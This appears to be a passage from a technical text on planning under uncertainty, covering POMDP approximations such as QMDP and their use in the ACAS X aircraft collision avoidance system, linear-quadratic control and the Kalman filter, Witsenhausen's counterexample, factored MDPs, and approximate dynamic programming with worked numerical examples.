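*Point-based* methods take advantage of this. They collect a sample of beliefs, usually by simulating actions and observations from the starting belief, and keep one linear function for each. To update the function for a sampled belief, the planner considers each action and works out which belief would follow each observation. It picks the best existing plan for each of those beliefs, combines the chosen plans, and keeps the action with the highest total value. The result is a linear function, so it also gives values for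 beliefs near the sampled one.

With ten actions, ten observations and 100 linear functions, an exact update creates up to 10²¹ candidates. A point-based update compares 10,000 values for each sampled belief, or a million for 100 beliefs. If the initial functions come from real plans, all later ones do too, so the method never overestimates what the decision-maker can achieve. It can underestimate the value of beliefs far from any sample, but this error shrinks as the samples cover the reachable beliefs more densely. Other planners search ahead from the current belief each time they act, instead of computing a value function for the whole belief space.

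### Assuming that the state will be revealed

A cheaper approximation, called QMDP, solves the problem as if the state were visible. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally with full sight of the state. QMDP chooses the action with the highest average of these values under the current belief:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

This method accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that it will disappear after one step. Under that assumption, gathering information has no value, because the decision-maker is about to learn the state anyway.

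In the tiger problem, QMDP happens to produce the right policy for a player who starts at 0.5. It recommends listening at 0.5 and 0.85 because listening loses 1, while opening the better door loses an expected 45 or 6.5. The calculation gives no credit to listening for helping to locate the tiger. QMDP also greatly overestimates the value of listening. At γ = 0.95, a player who could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, a discounted total of 200. QMDP therefore values listening at 0.5 at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189, when the true value is 19.4.

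Suppose the player can also wait, which brings a reward of 0 and no new information. QMDP assigns waiting and listening the same future value, so it rates waiting higher by 1. At a belief of 0.5, the player waits. The belief doesn't change, so the player waits forever and earns nothing, although the old policy would still be worth 19.4.

QMDP still improves on treating the most likely state as certain, which would lead a player to open a door after the first sound, or even before it. The approximation works best when all actions reveal about the same amount of information, because the decision-maker then has no reason to choose an action for what it reveals.

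### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses QMDP. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is mandatory on large passenger aircraft worldwide and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS projects flight paths in straight lines and applies many handwritten rules.

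These rules can fail when pilots behave unexpectedly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling it to climb. The second crew was descending, as TCAS had instructed. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

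ACAS X's developers specified a model and a set of costs, and a computer worked out the rules from them. The model has up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. In one version, a near mid-air collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01, so preventing one near-collision justifies up to 100 alerts. The planner works backwards from the time of a possible collision. In 2012, this calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes, with the expected cost of each instruction in each state.

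In flight, the system measures the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude every second and updates its belief. Direction is the least reliable measurement, with a typical error of 10 degrees. The system represents the belief as a set of weighted possible states, looks up the cost of each instruction in each state, and issues the instruction with the lowest weighted average cost.

In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) expected QMDP to work well for collision avoidance because the instruction the system gives has little effect on what its sensors reveal. The argument would be weaker for a drone with a forward-facing camera, because turning the drone changes the camera's view.

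QMDP can still recommend waiting. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the table sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. This surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting helps because the aircraft move randomly and the MDP models that movement, not because the measurements improve.

The developers compared the system with TCAS in simulated encounters. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports the results of another fifteen months of tuning.

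| Source | Change in near-collision risk | Change in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011 | −51% | −60% |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | −47% | −40% |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | −59% | −59% in the abstract, −50% in the main text |

The versions and the test encounters differ between rows, so the rows don't show steady progress. According to the 2011 report, the same system with perfect sensors would have issued alerts in 12% of encounters instead of 20%, and the risk of a near-collision would have been only slightly lower.

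Much of the tuning consisted of correcting the penalties. The first version in the 2013 paper reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts (instructions to climb or descend) than TCAS.

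Situations missing from the model caused other problems. The 2012 version issued over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the developers had not modelled such approaches. They later built a separate table for these approaches.

Katz (2025) counts ACAS X among the systems that regulators have validated and accepted. Since March 2025, European Union rules have required larger aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, or the latest TCAS, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. According to undated FAA slides, however, nobody had applied for certification under the first US standard, in effect since February 2020, and a revised standard was under review.

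## Linear systems with quadratic costs

A ship's distance from its course can take infinitely many values, so a planner can't list every state in a table. Control theory has exact solutions for some problems of this kind, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the cost of each step is a quadratic function of that state and action. If the controller can see the state, the optimal policy is called the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR).

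### Why the value function stays quadratic

In the usual notation of control theory, let $x$ be the ship's distance from its course and $u$ the helmsman's correction. The next position is $x + u + w$, where $w$ is a random push from wind and waves with mean 0 and variance 1. Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the helmsman wants to minimise the total.

With one step left, a correction would take effect too late to help, so the lowest cost is $x^2$. Now suppose that the lowest expected cost over some number of remaining steps is $px^2 + c$. With one more step to go, Bellman's equation gives

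$$V(x) = \min_u \big\{ x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2 \big\} + p + c.$$

The noise contributes only the separate term $p$, because its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The minimum is at $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x$, and substituting this gives

$$V(x) = \Big(1 + \frac{p}{1+p}\Big)x^2 + p + c.$$

The result is quadratic again, so for any number of remaining steps, two numbers describe the value function at every position. The rule for updating $p$ is called a *Riccati equation*.

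| Steps left | $p$ | Share of the deviation to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.615 | 0.615 |
| no last step | 1.618 | 0.618 |

In the last row, $p$ no longer changes, so $p = 1 + p/(1+p)$, or $p^2 = p + 1$. The positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618. The helmsman corrects 0.618 of the deviation at every step, a fraction called the *feedback gain*. Each further step adds $p$ to the constant, so the average cost is 1.618 per step. Correcting the whole deviation each time would cost an average of 2 per step, and never correcting would let the ship drift without limit.

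With several state variables and controls, $x$ and $u$ become vectors, the dynamics become $Ax + Bu + w$, and the cost becomes $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) gives the recursion for the matrix $P$ that replaces $p$:

$$P_{\text{new}} = Q + A^\top PA - A^\top PB\,(R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

For an aircraft with ten state variables, $P$ has 55 distinct entries, while a table with ten levels for each variable would have ten billion. The noise variance doesn't appear in the recursion, so the best gain would still be 0.618 in a storm with a noise variance of 100, although the helmsman's average cost would rise to 161.8.

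### The Kalman filter

Suppose the navigator measures the ship's position with an error of variance 1. If all the noise is normally distributed, the belief state is a normal distribution, and its mean and variance describe it completely. The *Kalman filter* updates these two numbers after each action and measurement.

Let $s$ be the variance of the predicted position before a measurement. The filter moves the prediction a fraction $s/(s+1)$ of the way towards the measurement. This reduces the variance to $s/(s+1)$, and the next random push adds 1. In the long run, $s = 1 + s/(s+1)$, which is the same equation as before, so the variance is 1.618 before a measurement and 0.618 after it.

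The numbers agree because estimation and control are dual problems. In general, the equation for the filter's variance is the Riccati equation with $A$ transposed, the transposed sensor matrix in place of $B$, and the noise variances in place of the costs. In this example all of these are 1.

If the navigator predicts a position of 2 and measures 3, the new estimate is 2 + 0.618 × 1 = 2.618. The helmsman then corrects by 0.618 × 2.618 = 1.618, and the next prediction is 1.

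### Separating estimation from control

Applying the LQR gain to the Kalman filter's estimate, as the helmsman did here, is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. It is optimal even though it treats the best estimate as if it were the true state, a property called *certainty equivalence*. Engineers can also design the estimator and the control rule independently (the *separation principle*), because the filter doesn't depend on the costs and the feedback gain doesn't depend on the noise or the sensors.

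*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a weaker, more general form of separation that also holds for POMDPs, in which the "estimate" is the whole belief state. Certainty equivalence can fail in POMDPs, as it does in the tiger game, but in the linear-quadratic problem the mean of the belief is enough to choose the optimal control.

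The proof has three steps. First, when $p$ = 1.618, the following holds for any state and any action:

$$x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2 = px^2 + (1+p)(u + 0.618x)^2$$

Averaging this equation and adding it up over time makes the terms in $px^2$ cancel between neighbouring steps. For any policy that keeps the ship from drifting without limit, this leaves

$$\text{average cost} = 1.618 + 2.618 \times \text{average of } (u + 0.618x)^2.$$

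A helmsman who sees the position can make the last term zero. One who doesn't can write the position as the estimate $\hat{x}$ plus an error. Given the measurements, the error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with anything that the helmsman calculates from them. The second step uses this to split the last term:

$$\text{average of } (u + 0.618x)^2 = \text{average of } (u + 0.618\hat{x})^2 + 0.382 \times \text{error variance}$$

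Setting $u = -0.618\hat{x}$ makes the first part zero. The second part is 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.236, which adds 2.618 × 0.236 = 0.618 to the average cost, for a total of 2.236.

The third step is to show that no policy can reduce the error variance. The helmsman knows all past corrections and can subtract their effects from both the position and the measurements, which leaves the same estimation problem under every policy. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) points out that early papers often assumed this without proving it. In continuous time the proof is difficult, because a nonlinear rule reacts to the measurements at once and might extract more information from them. In discrete time, each action can affect only later measurements, so the argument can proceed one step at a time.

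In this example, each unit of error variance adds exactly 1 to the average cost, so a better sensor lowers the average cost by as much as it lowers the error variance. Halving the variance of the measurement noise reduces the error variance from 0.618 to 0.366, which saves about 0.25 per step. If every measurement arrived one step late, the average cost would rise to 3.236. The helmsman's rule would be the same in all three cases.

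The third step also explains why the helmsman never has a reason to steer differently just to learn the ship's position. If the rudder's effect is unknown, the helmsman does have a reason to steer differently, because corrections also reveal information about that effect. Controlling a system while learning how it responds is known as dual control.

### What the result depends on

In *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, Powell (2019) calls the linear rule a by-product of the problem's special structure, which has quadratic costs, additive noise and no limits on the controls. Changing any of these can change the best policy.

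- **Quadratic costs.** Suppose only the final position matters, and each unit on the side of the rocks costs 9 while each unit on the open side costs 1. The helmsman should then allow only a 10% chance of ending up on the side of the rocks. With a predicted variance of 1.618, this means aiming 1.63 units to the open side of the course. A better sensor would reduce this distance, so the control rule now depends on the uncertainty.
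- **Additive noise.** If the strength of each correction varies randomly by 50% (one standard deviation), larger corrections add more noise. Even a helmsman who sees the position should then reduce the gain from 0.618 to 0.554.
- **No limits on the controls.** If the rudder can turn only so far, the value function is no longer quadratic. Engineers often turn to model predictive control, which plans a limited number of steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again.

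The assumption that noise is normally distributed is less important. Georgiou and Lindquist prove a separation result for a broad class of noise that includes sudden jumps, provided that the feedback loop is well defined for every possible path of the noise. The control rule stays linear in the estimate, but the estimate must be the true conditional mean rather than the Kalman filter's output, and the conditional mean may be a complicated function of the measurements.

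The proof also assumes that the controller remembers all earlier measurements and actions, which is easy to overlook when a single controller makes all the decisions.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise in which the best policy is nonlinear. Two controllers act in turn. The first sees the starting state $x_0$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and moves it to $x_1$ at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the distance. The second sees $x_1$ plus noise of variance 1 and can move the state at no cost. The final cost is the square of the state's remaining distance from zero.

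If the second controller also knew $x_0$, the total cost would be zero, because the first controller would do nothing and the second would remove the whole deviation. Otherwise, the second controller must estimate $x_1$, and the first can make this easier. For example, the first controller can move every positive state to 4 and every negative state to −4. The second then needs to determine only the sign, and the noise makes it get the sign wrong only about once in 30,000 times.

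| First controller's rule | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| remove the whole deviation | 1.000 |
| do nothing | 0.962 |
| best linear rule | 0.960 |
| move to 5 or −5, Witsenhausen's choice | 0.404 |
| move to 4 or −4 | 0.365 |
| rule found by numerical search | 0.174 |

The comparison can be made by hand, as Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. They prove that the rule with levels at 4 and −4 has a cost below 0.3742. Moving the state contributes about 0.363 to the cost, and nearly all the rest of the bound is a loose upper estimate of the cost of misreading signs.

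*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that ordinary dynamic programming doesn't apply because the second controller does not see both observations. The value of an intermediate state such as $x_1 = 3$ depends on what the first controller would have done from every other starting point, because those choices determine how the second controller interprets a measurement near 3. A single controller who forgot $x_0$ between the two steps would have the same difficulty, as in a limited-memory influence diagram.

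Improving one rule at a time doesn't solve the problem either. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller's best response is linear, and vice versa. Neither controller can therefore improve on the best linear pair by changing its rule alone, although changing both rules together can reduce the cost by more than half.

### Where Witsenhausen's problem stands in 2026

Nobody has found the exact optimum for Witsenhausen's original numbers. But in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) determined exactly when a linear rule is optimal. The measurement noise has variance 1, the starting state has standard deviation σ, and the penalty for the first controller's move is $k^2$ times the squared distance. If σ is at most 1/2, the linear rule is optimal for every $k$. For larger σ, it is optimal only if $k$ is at or above a threshold,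 which rises towards 2 as σ grows. Witsenhausen used σ = 5 and $k$ = 0.2. At that σ the threshold is about 1.98, so the penalty would have to be about 98 times as large for a linear rule to be optimal.

Above the threshold, the gain solves a single equation. Below it, no optimal rule for the first controller is *tame*, meaning that it belongs to a broad class of functions that can't oscillate forever. This class includes every function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, so no step function with finitely many steps can be exactly optimal.

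The proof shows why the optimal rule can't approach a straight line even far from zero. If it did, the first controller could choose a distant point and move all the states beyond it to a single level, which the second controller would identify almost without error. Below the threshold, this would lower the total cost. The reduction can be tiny because such states are very rare, and Lu and Li don't claim that tame rules must perform noticeably worse.

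They also searched numerically for better rules at 192 combinations of σ and $k$. They found improvements on the best linear rule at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary and at none of the 86 above it. The searches may have missed improvements confined to extreme states. Their search at Witsenhausen's parameter values produced the cost of 0.174 in the table.

In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived a lower bound on the optimal cost for versions of the problem in which the state is a vector of any finite length. According to Lu and Li, comparing such bounds with known strategies shows that the strategies are within a constant factor of the optimum for all parameter values. No linear rule has this guarantee, because rules that move the state to separate levels can outperform the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

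Adding a third controller makes even the linear version difficult. Zhu and Başar restricted the first two controllers to linear rules. Each later controller sees a noisy measurement of the state left by the previous one. At a starting variance of 25, they found three local minima. The best has a cost of 0.901 and divides the work between the first two controllers, while the other two each have a cost of 0.958. If the variance is below about 21.9, it is better for the first controller to remove nearly the whole deviation. If it is above about 28.2, it is better for the first two to do almost nothing. The best linear rules change abruptly at both thresholds.

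### No guaranteed margin for model error

Even a single LQG controller with full memory can fail if the model is slightly wrong. In continuous time, an LQR controller that observes the state has a guaranteed safety margin. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, for the usual form of the cost, the system stays stable if the controls are anywhere from half as strong as modeled to arbitrarily stronger.

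Engineers wondered whether a similar guarantee held once a Kalman filter supplied the state. The entire abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reads "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one sensor. The feedback gain is proportional to $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and the filter gain to $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+n}$, where $q$ is the weight on deviations and $n$ is the intensity of the disturbances. The filter is designed for the control's nominal strength, and if the true strength exceeds this by a fraction greater than $1/(fd)$, the system becomes unstable.

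With $q = n = 1$, the limit is 5.6%. With both at 10,000, it is about 0.01%, and larger values make it arbitrarily small. The ship example does not show this danger, because its controller would remain stable until the rudder was six times as strong as the model assumed.

Doyle's result is consistent with the separation principle, which guarantees the lowest average cost only if the model is exact. But it means that engineers must check the safety margin of each design separately. Doyle observed that margins shrink when the designer puts less weight on control effort or assumes larger disturbances, two changes that control engineers had often thought would make a design less sensitive to errors. He suggested making the filter deliberately suboptimal by adding fictitious noise to its model. Later methods optimise against model error directly. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, LQG control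 found uses in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models are often available.

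## Compact models and approximate value functions

The Riccati equation can replace a table of values because the value function of a linear-quadratic problem has a known shape. Most large problems have no such formula, and their tables grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. Thirty yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and a full transition table for one action would have about 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Planners respond by describing the model more compactly, approximating the value function, or doing both.

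### Factored models

Suppose the next value of each of the thirty facts depends on only three facts. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, so eight probabilities describe how one fact changes, and 30 × 8 = 240 describe the whole effect of an action. An MDP written this way is a *factored MDP*. It is usually drawn as a graph with one node for each fact now, one for each fact at the next step, and arrows showing which facts affect which. The planner multiplies the probabilities of the facts' next values to get the probability of a complete next state.

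Moving to the next room changes only the office robot's location, while mail, coffee requests and mess arrive independently. Boutilier and colleagues describe this action with 66 numbers instead of the 160,000 in the full table for 400 states. If two effects are linked, as when a robot that loses its coffee often drops the mail too, an extra arrow between the two facts records the link.

Even these small tables contain repetition. When the robot tries to deliver coffee, the chance that a request is open afterwards depends on the robot's location, whether it has coffee, and whether a request was already open. That makes 20 combinations, but three rules cover them all. An open request stays open with probability 0.05 if the robot is in the user's office with coffee, and with probability 1 otherwise. If no request was open, a new one arrives with probability 0.2.

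### Grouping states that share a value

A compact model doesn't help much if the planner still has to update every state separately. Suppose the robot has one action left and earns 1 if no request is open afterwards. The rules for delivering coffee sort all 400 states into three groups:

| States | Number of states | Value of trying to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| request open, robot in the office with coffee | 20 | 0.95 |
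| request open, any other situation | 180 | 0 |
| no request open | 200 | 0.8 |

The planner can find these groups from the rules without listing the states. It does the same for the other actions and picks the best action in each group, splitting a group where necessary. It then moves one step further back and divides the groups again according to the facts that influence the robot's location and whether it has coffee.

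*Structured policy iteration* uses this idea to evaluate and improve policies. It stores the policy and the value function as decision trees, which test one fact at each branching and hold one action or value at each leaf. Boutilier and colleagues report that in one artificial manufacturing problem with 1.7 million states, the value function needed only 40,000 leaves. A later version used decision diagrams, which merge identical branches, and solved the same problem in seven minutes on 1990s computers. The value function had only 178 distinct values.

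These savings depend on the problem. When every state has a different value, the tree method does as much work as an ordinary planner and also builds a complete tree, which made it about 100 times slower. In one such problem with ten facts, merging states with nearly equal values cut the computing time by a factor of 50, with an average error of 0.5%.

A cruder form of *state abstraction* drops some facts. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, start with the facts that matter most to the reward, add every fact that can influence those, and delete the rest. If coffee matters far more than mail or tidiness, the robot needs only its location, whether it has coffee and whether a request is open, which leaves 20 states. The planner can also bound the loss in advance. If the ignored rewards vary by at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the simplified policy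 loses at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. However, the method ranks facts without considering what the robot can control, so it may keep an important fact that no action affects and drop a less important one that the robot could easily change for the better.

### Why a small model can have a large value function

Whether a fact holds at the next step may depend on only three others, but those three depend on further facts, so after a few steps every fact can matter. For example, suppose a conveyor belt has 29 places, each holding a marked or an unmarked box. The boxes move one place at each step, and whenever a marked box leaves the belt, a lamp turns on if it was off and off if it was on. The owner earns a reward of 1 if the lamp is on after 29 steps.

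Each fact in this model depends on at most two others, but changing any one of the thirty facts changes the final state of the lamp. A decision tree for the value therefore has to test all thirty on every branch and needs a billion leaves. A decision diagram needs only 59 branching points, because it only has to track whether the number of switches so far is odd or even.

A better representation solves the problem here, but not in every case. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues construct factored MDPs that have no compact good policy in any standard representation, assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that small circuits can't solve every problem in PSPACE.

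The construction uses a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a checker with little. The checker asks random questions, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Every problem in PSPACE has such a conversation, in which a good prover can always establish a true claim and no prover has more than a tiny chance of establishing a false one. In the MDP, the state is the checker's memory, the actions are the prover's replies, and the only reward comes when the checker accepts. The model is small because each bit of memory depends on a few neighbouring bits. But a good policy has to choose replies as a good prover would, so if such a policy always fitted into a small circuit, small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE.

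In these MDPs, even the description of a good policy is too long, which is worse than a solution being hard to find. A valid colouring of a map, for example, may take a long time to find but is short to write down. The result applies even to policies that earn only a modest fraction of the best reward. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) proves a similar result for optimal policies under a different standard assumption.

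Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, find the same gap for circuits with a fixed number of layers. In a broad class of MDPs, small circuits of this kind can represent the transitions and rewards, but any such circuit for the optimal action values must be exponentially large.

### Fitting values with features

*Approximate dynamic programming* accepts some error in the values in return for a representation of manageable size. The planner chooses *features*, which are numbers calculated from the state, and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them:

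$$\hat V(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \cdots + w_K\phi_K(s)$$

With one feature for each of thirty facts and a constant, the planner has to find 31 weights instead of a billion values.

The simplest choice is *state aggregation*, which gives every state in a group the same value. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, applied it to the video game Tetris, which has about 10⁶¹ states in their formulation. They described each wall of bricks by its height and number of holes, which gives 4,221 combinations. They also proved that with aggregation, a suitable form of value iteration always converges, and that the result is accurate if the true values vary little within each group.

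Small errors in the values can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the owner of the ageing machine stores a single value for both conditions and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the two Bellman updates. The estimate settles at 70, within 7.2 of both true values (77.1 and 64.4). But the choice between actions depends on differences between the values of the states they lead to, and when Good and Worn share one value, a repair appears to achieve nothing. The owner therefore never repairs the machine, and a Worn one is worth 40 instead of 64.4.

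### Approximate linear programming

Another way to find the weights is to put the weighted sum into the linear program for the exact values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_s c(s)\,\hat V(s) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \hat V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a
\end{aligned}
$$

The unknowns are now the $K$ weights. The numbers $c(s)$ determine how much accuracy matters in each state. In the exact program, any positive $c(s)$ give the same answer, but here they affect the result because improving the fit in one state can worsen it in another.

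De Farias and Van Roy, in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, prove an error bound for this method. If the features include a constant and the numbers $c(s)$ add up to 1, then

$$\sum_s c(s)\,\big|V^*(s) - \hat V(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \min_{w}\, \max_s \Big|V^*(s) - \sum_k w_k\phi_k(s)\Big|.$$

The right-hand side contains the error of the best possible weights, measured in the state where that error is largest. If some weights reproduce the optimal values exactly, the program finds those values. If the best weights give values within 1 of the optimal values in every state, the average error of the program's answer is at most 20 at γ = 0.9 and at most 200 at γ = 0.99.

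De Farias and Van Roy call this bound very loose. When a constant is the only feature for the machine problem, the best constant is about 70.8, with an error of 6.4, so the bound allows an average error of up to 127. The program returns 100, the lowest constant that satisfies the inequality for running a Good machine. With equal weights on the two states, its average error is 29.

The bound also doesn't directly limit how much the resulting policy loses. The loss depends on the errors in the states the policy visits, but the planner must choose $c(s)$ before knowing the policy. De Farias and Van Roy suggest solving the program several times, adjusting $c(s)$ after each solution to reflect how often the latest policy visits each state.

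The program still has one inequality for every pair of state and action. With a billion states and ten actions, there are ten billion inequalities, so planners usually work with a sample of them.

Most applications fix the features in advance. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, instead apply a Bellman update to the current estimate and add the result as a new feature. For the machine, the update turns the constant estimate (100, 100) into (100, 94). With this second feature, the program can represent any pair of values and finds the correct ones immediately. Larger problems take more rounds, but Fathi and Lee prove that the method converges to the optimal values if the program includes every inequality. If the inequalities are sampled, they can guarantee, under further conditions, that the estimate improves at a chosen set of states and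 that the method eventually stops, but not that the final values are close to optimal.

### A fit that diverges

Value iteration can be combined with least-squares fitting by repeatedly updating the values and finding the weights that best fit the updated values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show with two states that this method can fail completely. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. There are no choices and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ gives the exact answer.

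Both states lead to the second, so the Bellman update gives each of them a target of $2\gamma w$. The new weight $w'$ minimises

$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w' = 6\gamma w$, or

$$w' = \frac{6\gamma}{5}\,w.$$

If γ is greater than 5/6, the weight grows at every update unless it starts at zero. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, so a starting weight of 1 becomes about 2.2 after ten updates and 2,200 after a hundred.

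The error grows because of the fitting step. The Bellman update still reduces the largest error by a factor of γ. With $w$ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it turns the estimates (1, 2) into the targets (1.8, 1.8). No weight can give both states the value 1.8, and the best fit is (1.08, 2.16). Fitting therefore raises the largest error by a factor of 6/5, which more than cancels the reduction from the update.

Three conditions together cause this. First, the states share a weight, so raising the estimate for the first state also raises it for the second. Second, the targets come from the planner's own estimates, a practice called *bootstrapping*. Third, the fit gives both states equal importance, although the process leaves the first state after one step and never returns. In reinforcement learning, where the third condition usually comes from *off-policy* data (data gathered under a different policy), researchers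 call the combination the *deadly triad*.

### Which remedies carry guarantees

Removing any one ingredient makes the example converge. With a separate value for each state, the method is exact value iteration. Aggregation also shares values between states, but it is safe because it replaces the targets in a group with their average, which can't exceed the largest of them. Without bootstrapping, the planner fits the weights to the total rewards from complete simulated runs. These totals are all zero here, so the first fit gives $w = 0$. In problems with random outcomes, the totals vary a lot from run to run, so the planner needs many runs.

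The planner can also weight the states by how often the process visits them. If the process starts in the first state, that state accounts for a share 1 − γ of the discounted visits and the second state for a share γ. With these weights, the multiplier is $\gamma(2 + 2\gamma)/(1 + 3\gamma)$, which is below 1 for every discount factor below 1. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.92.

Temporal-difference learning, which makes similar updates from sampled transitions, is guaranteed to converge if the estimate is a weighted sum of features, the policy is fixed, and the data come from that policy. The fixed-policy condition matters because a planner looking for the best policy keeps changing its policy. Fairbank and Alonso prove that this method and several related ones can diverge when the policy always picks the action that currently looks best.

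Approximate linear programming avoids repeated fitting. In the two-state example, its inequalities are $w \ge 2\gamma w$ and $2w \ge 2\gamma w$, and it returns $w = 0$ for every discount factor. Deep reinforcement learning often uses a *target network*, a copy of the weights that is held fixed for a while and used to compute the targets. A target network alone doesn't help in the two-state example, because each least-squares fit already uses fixed targets. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) combines a target network with a model that has more weights than data points. With enough suitable features, the fit in the two-state example would match both targets exactly, which again amounts to exact value iteration.

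### A neural network against inventory rules

Few guarantees exist for neural networks, so experiments are needed to show how well they work in practice. In *A Computational Method for Solving the Stochastic Joint Replenishment Problem*, Ata, van Eekelen and Zhong (2025) tested a neural network on a classic inventory problem. A warehouse stocks several items with random demand. Every order has a fixed cost, however many items it includes, so ordering items together saves money. The warehouse also pays to hold stock and pays a penalty when customers have to wait.

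Ata and colleagues approximated the problem in continuous time and trained networks on simulated stock levels to estimate the value function and its slope. They turned the result into an ordering policy and simulated it in the original problem. For seven problems with two items, they could compute the optimal policy by policy iteration, and it was 0.01% to 0.69% cheaper than the network's policy.

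Exact methods could not solve the larger problems, so Ata and colleagues compared the network with five established rules whose parameters they had tuned. Two of these rules did best. Under the *total-demand rule*, the warehouse refills every item once total demand since the last order reaches a threshold. Under the *can-order rule*, the warehouse places an order when any item falls to its reorder point, and includes other items that are also fairly low. The table shows how much more these two rules cost than the network's policy in six of the 27 twelve-item problems. All six have the highest fixed cost.

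| Variability of demand | Penalty for waiting | Total-demand rule | Can-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 10 | −0.05% | 14.4% |
| low | 100 | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| medium | 10 | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| medium | 100 | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| high | 10 | 1.2% | 24.8% |
| high | 100 | 16.4% | 2.5% |

The network's policy cost over 1% less than the best rule for each problem in 16 of the 27 problems, with a largest saving of 5.9%, and was within 1% in the other 11. It also beat the best rule in all nine problems with fifty items, by up to 5.59%. Training took about two and a half hours for twelve items and four hours for fifty, so training time did not grow exponentially with the number of items.

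A company that already uses the right rule would therefore save at most a few per cent, while one that uses the wrong rule could save far more. Nobody knows how close the network comes to the optimum with twelve or fifty items, because there is no exact solution to compare it with.

The network also depended on the older methods. Its training had to concentrate on stock levels that a good policy would visit, and in most cases Ata and colleagues used the can-order rule to find them. For the two-item problem with highly variable demand, they used the exact optimal policy, which would not be available for a large problem. This supports Büyüktahtakın's view that deep learning complements the optimisation methods of operations research rather than replacing them.

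## Looking ahead from the current state, and four kinds of policy

The methods so far do most of their computation before the first decision, preparing values or actions for every state that might come up. A planner can instead start from the current state, compute only the next action, carry it out, observe the result and plan again. The number of states then matters much less, because most of them never come up. How far ahead the planner looks and how it treats chance matter more.

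A planner who looks too few periods ahead can keep repeating the same mistake. Repairing the Worn machine is worthwhile only if at least three periods remain, so an owner who looks two periods ahead and replans every period never repairs it. Under this policy, the Worn machine is worth 40 instead of 64.4.

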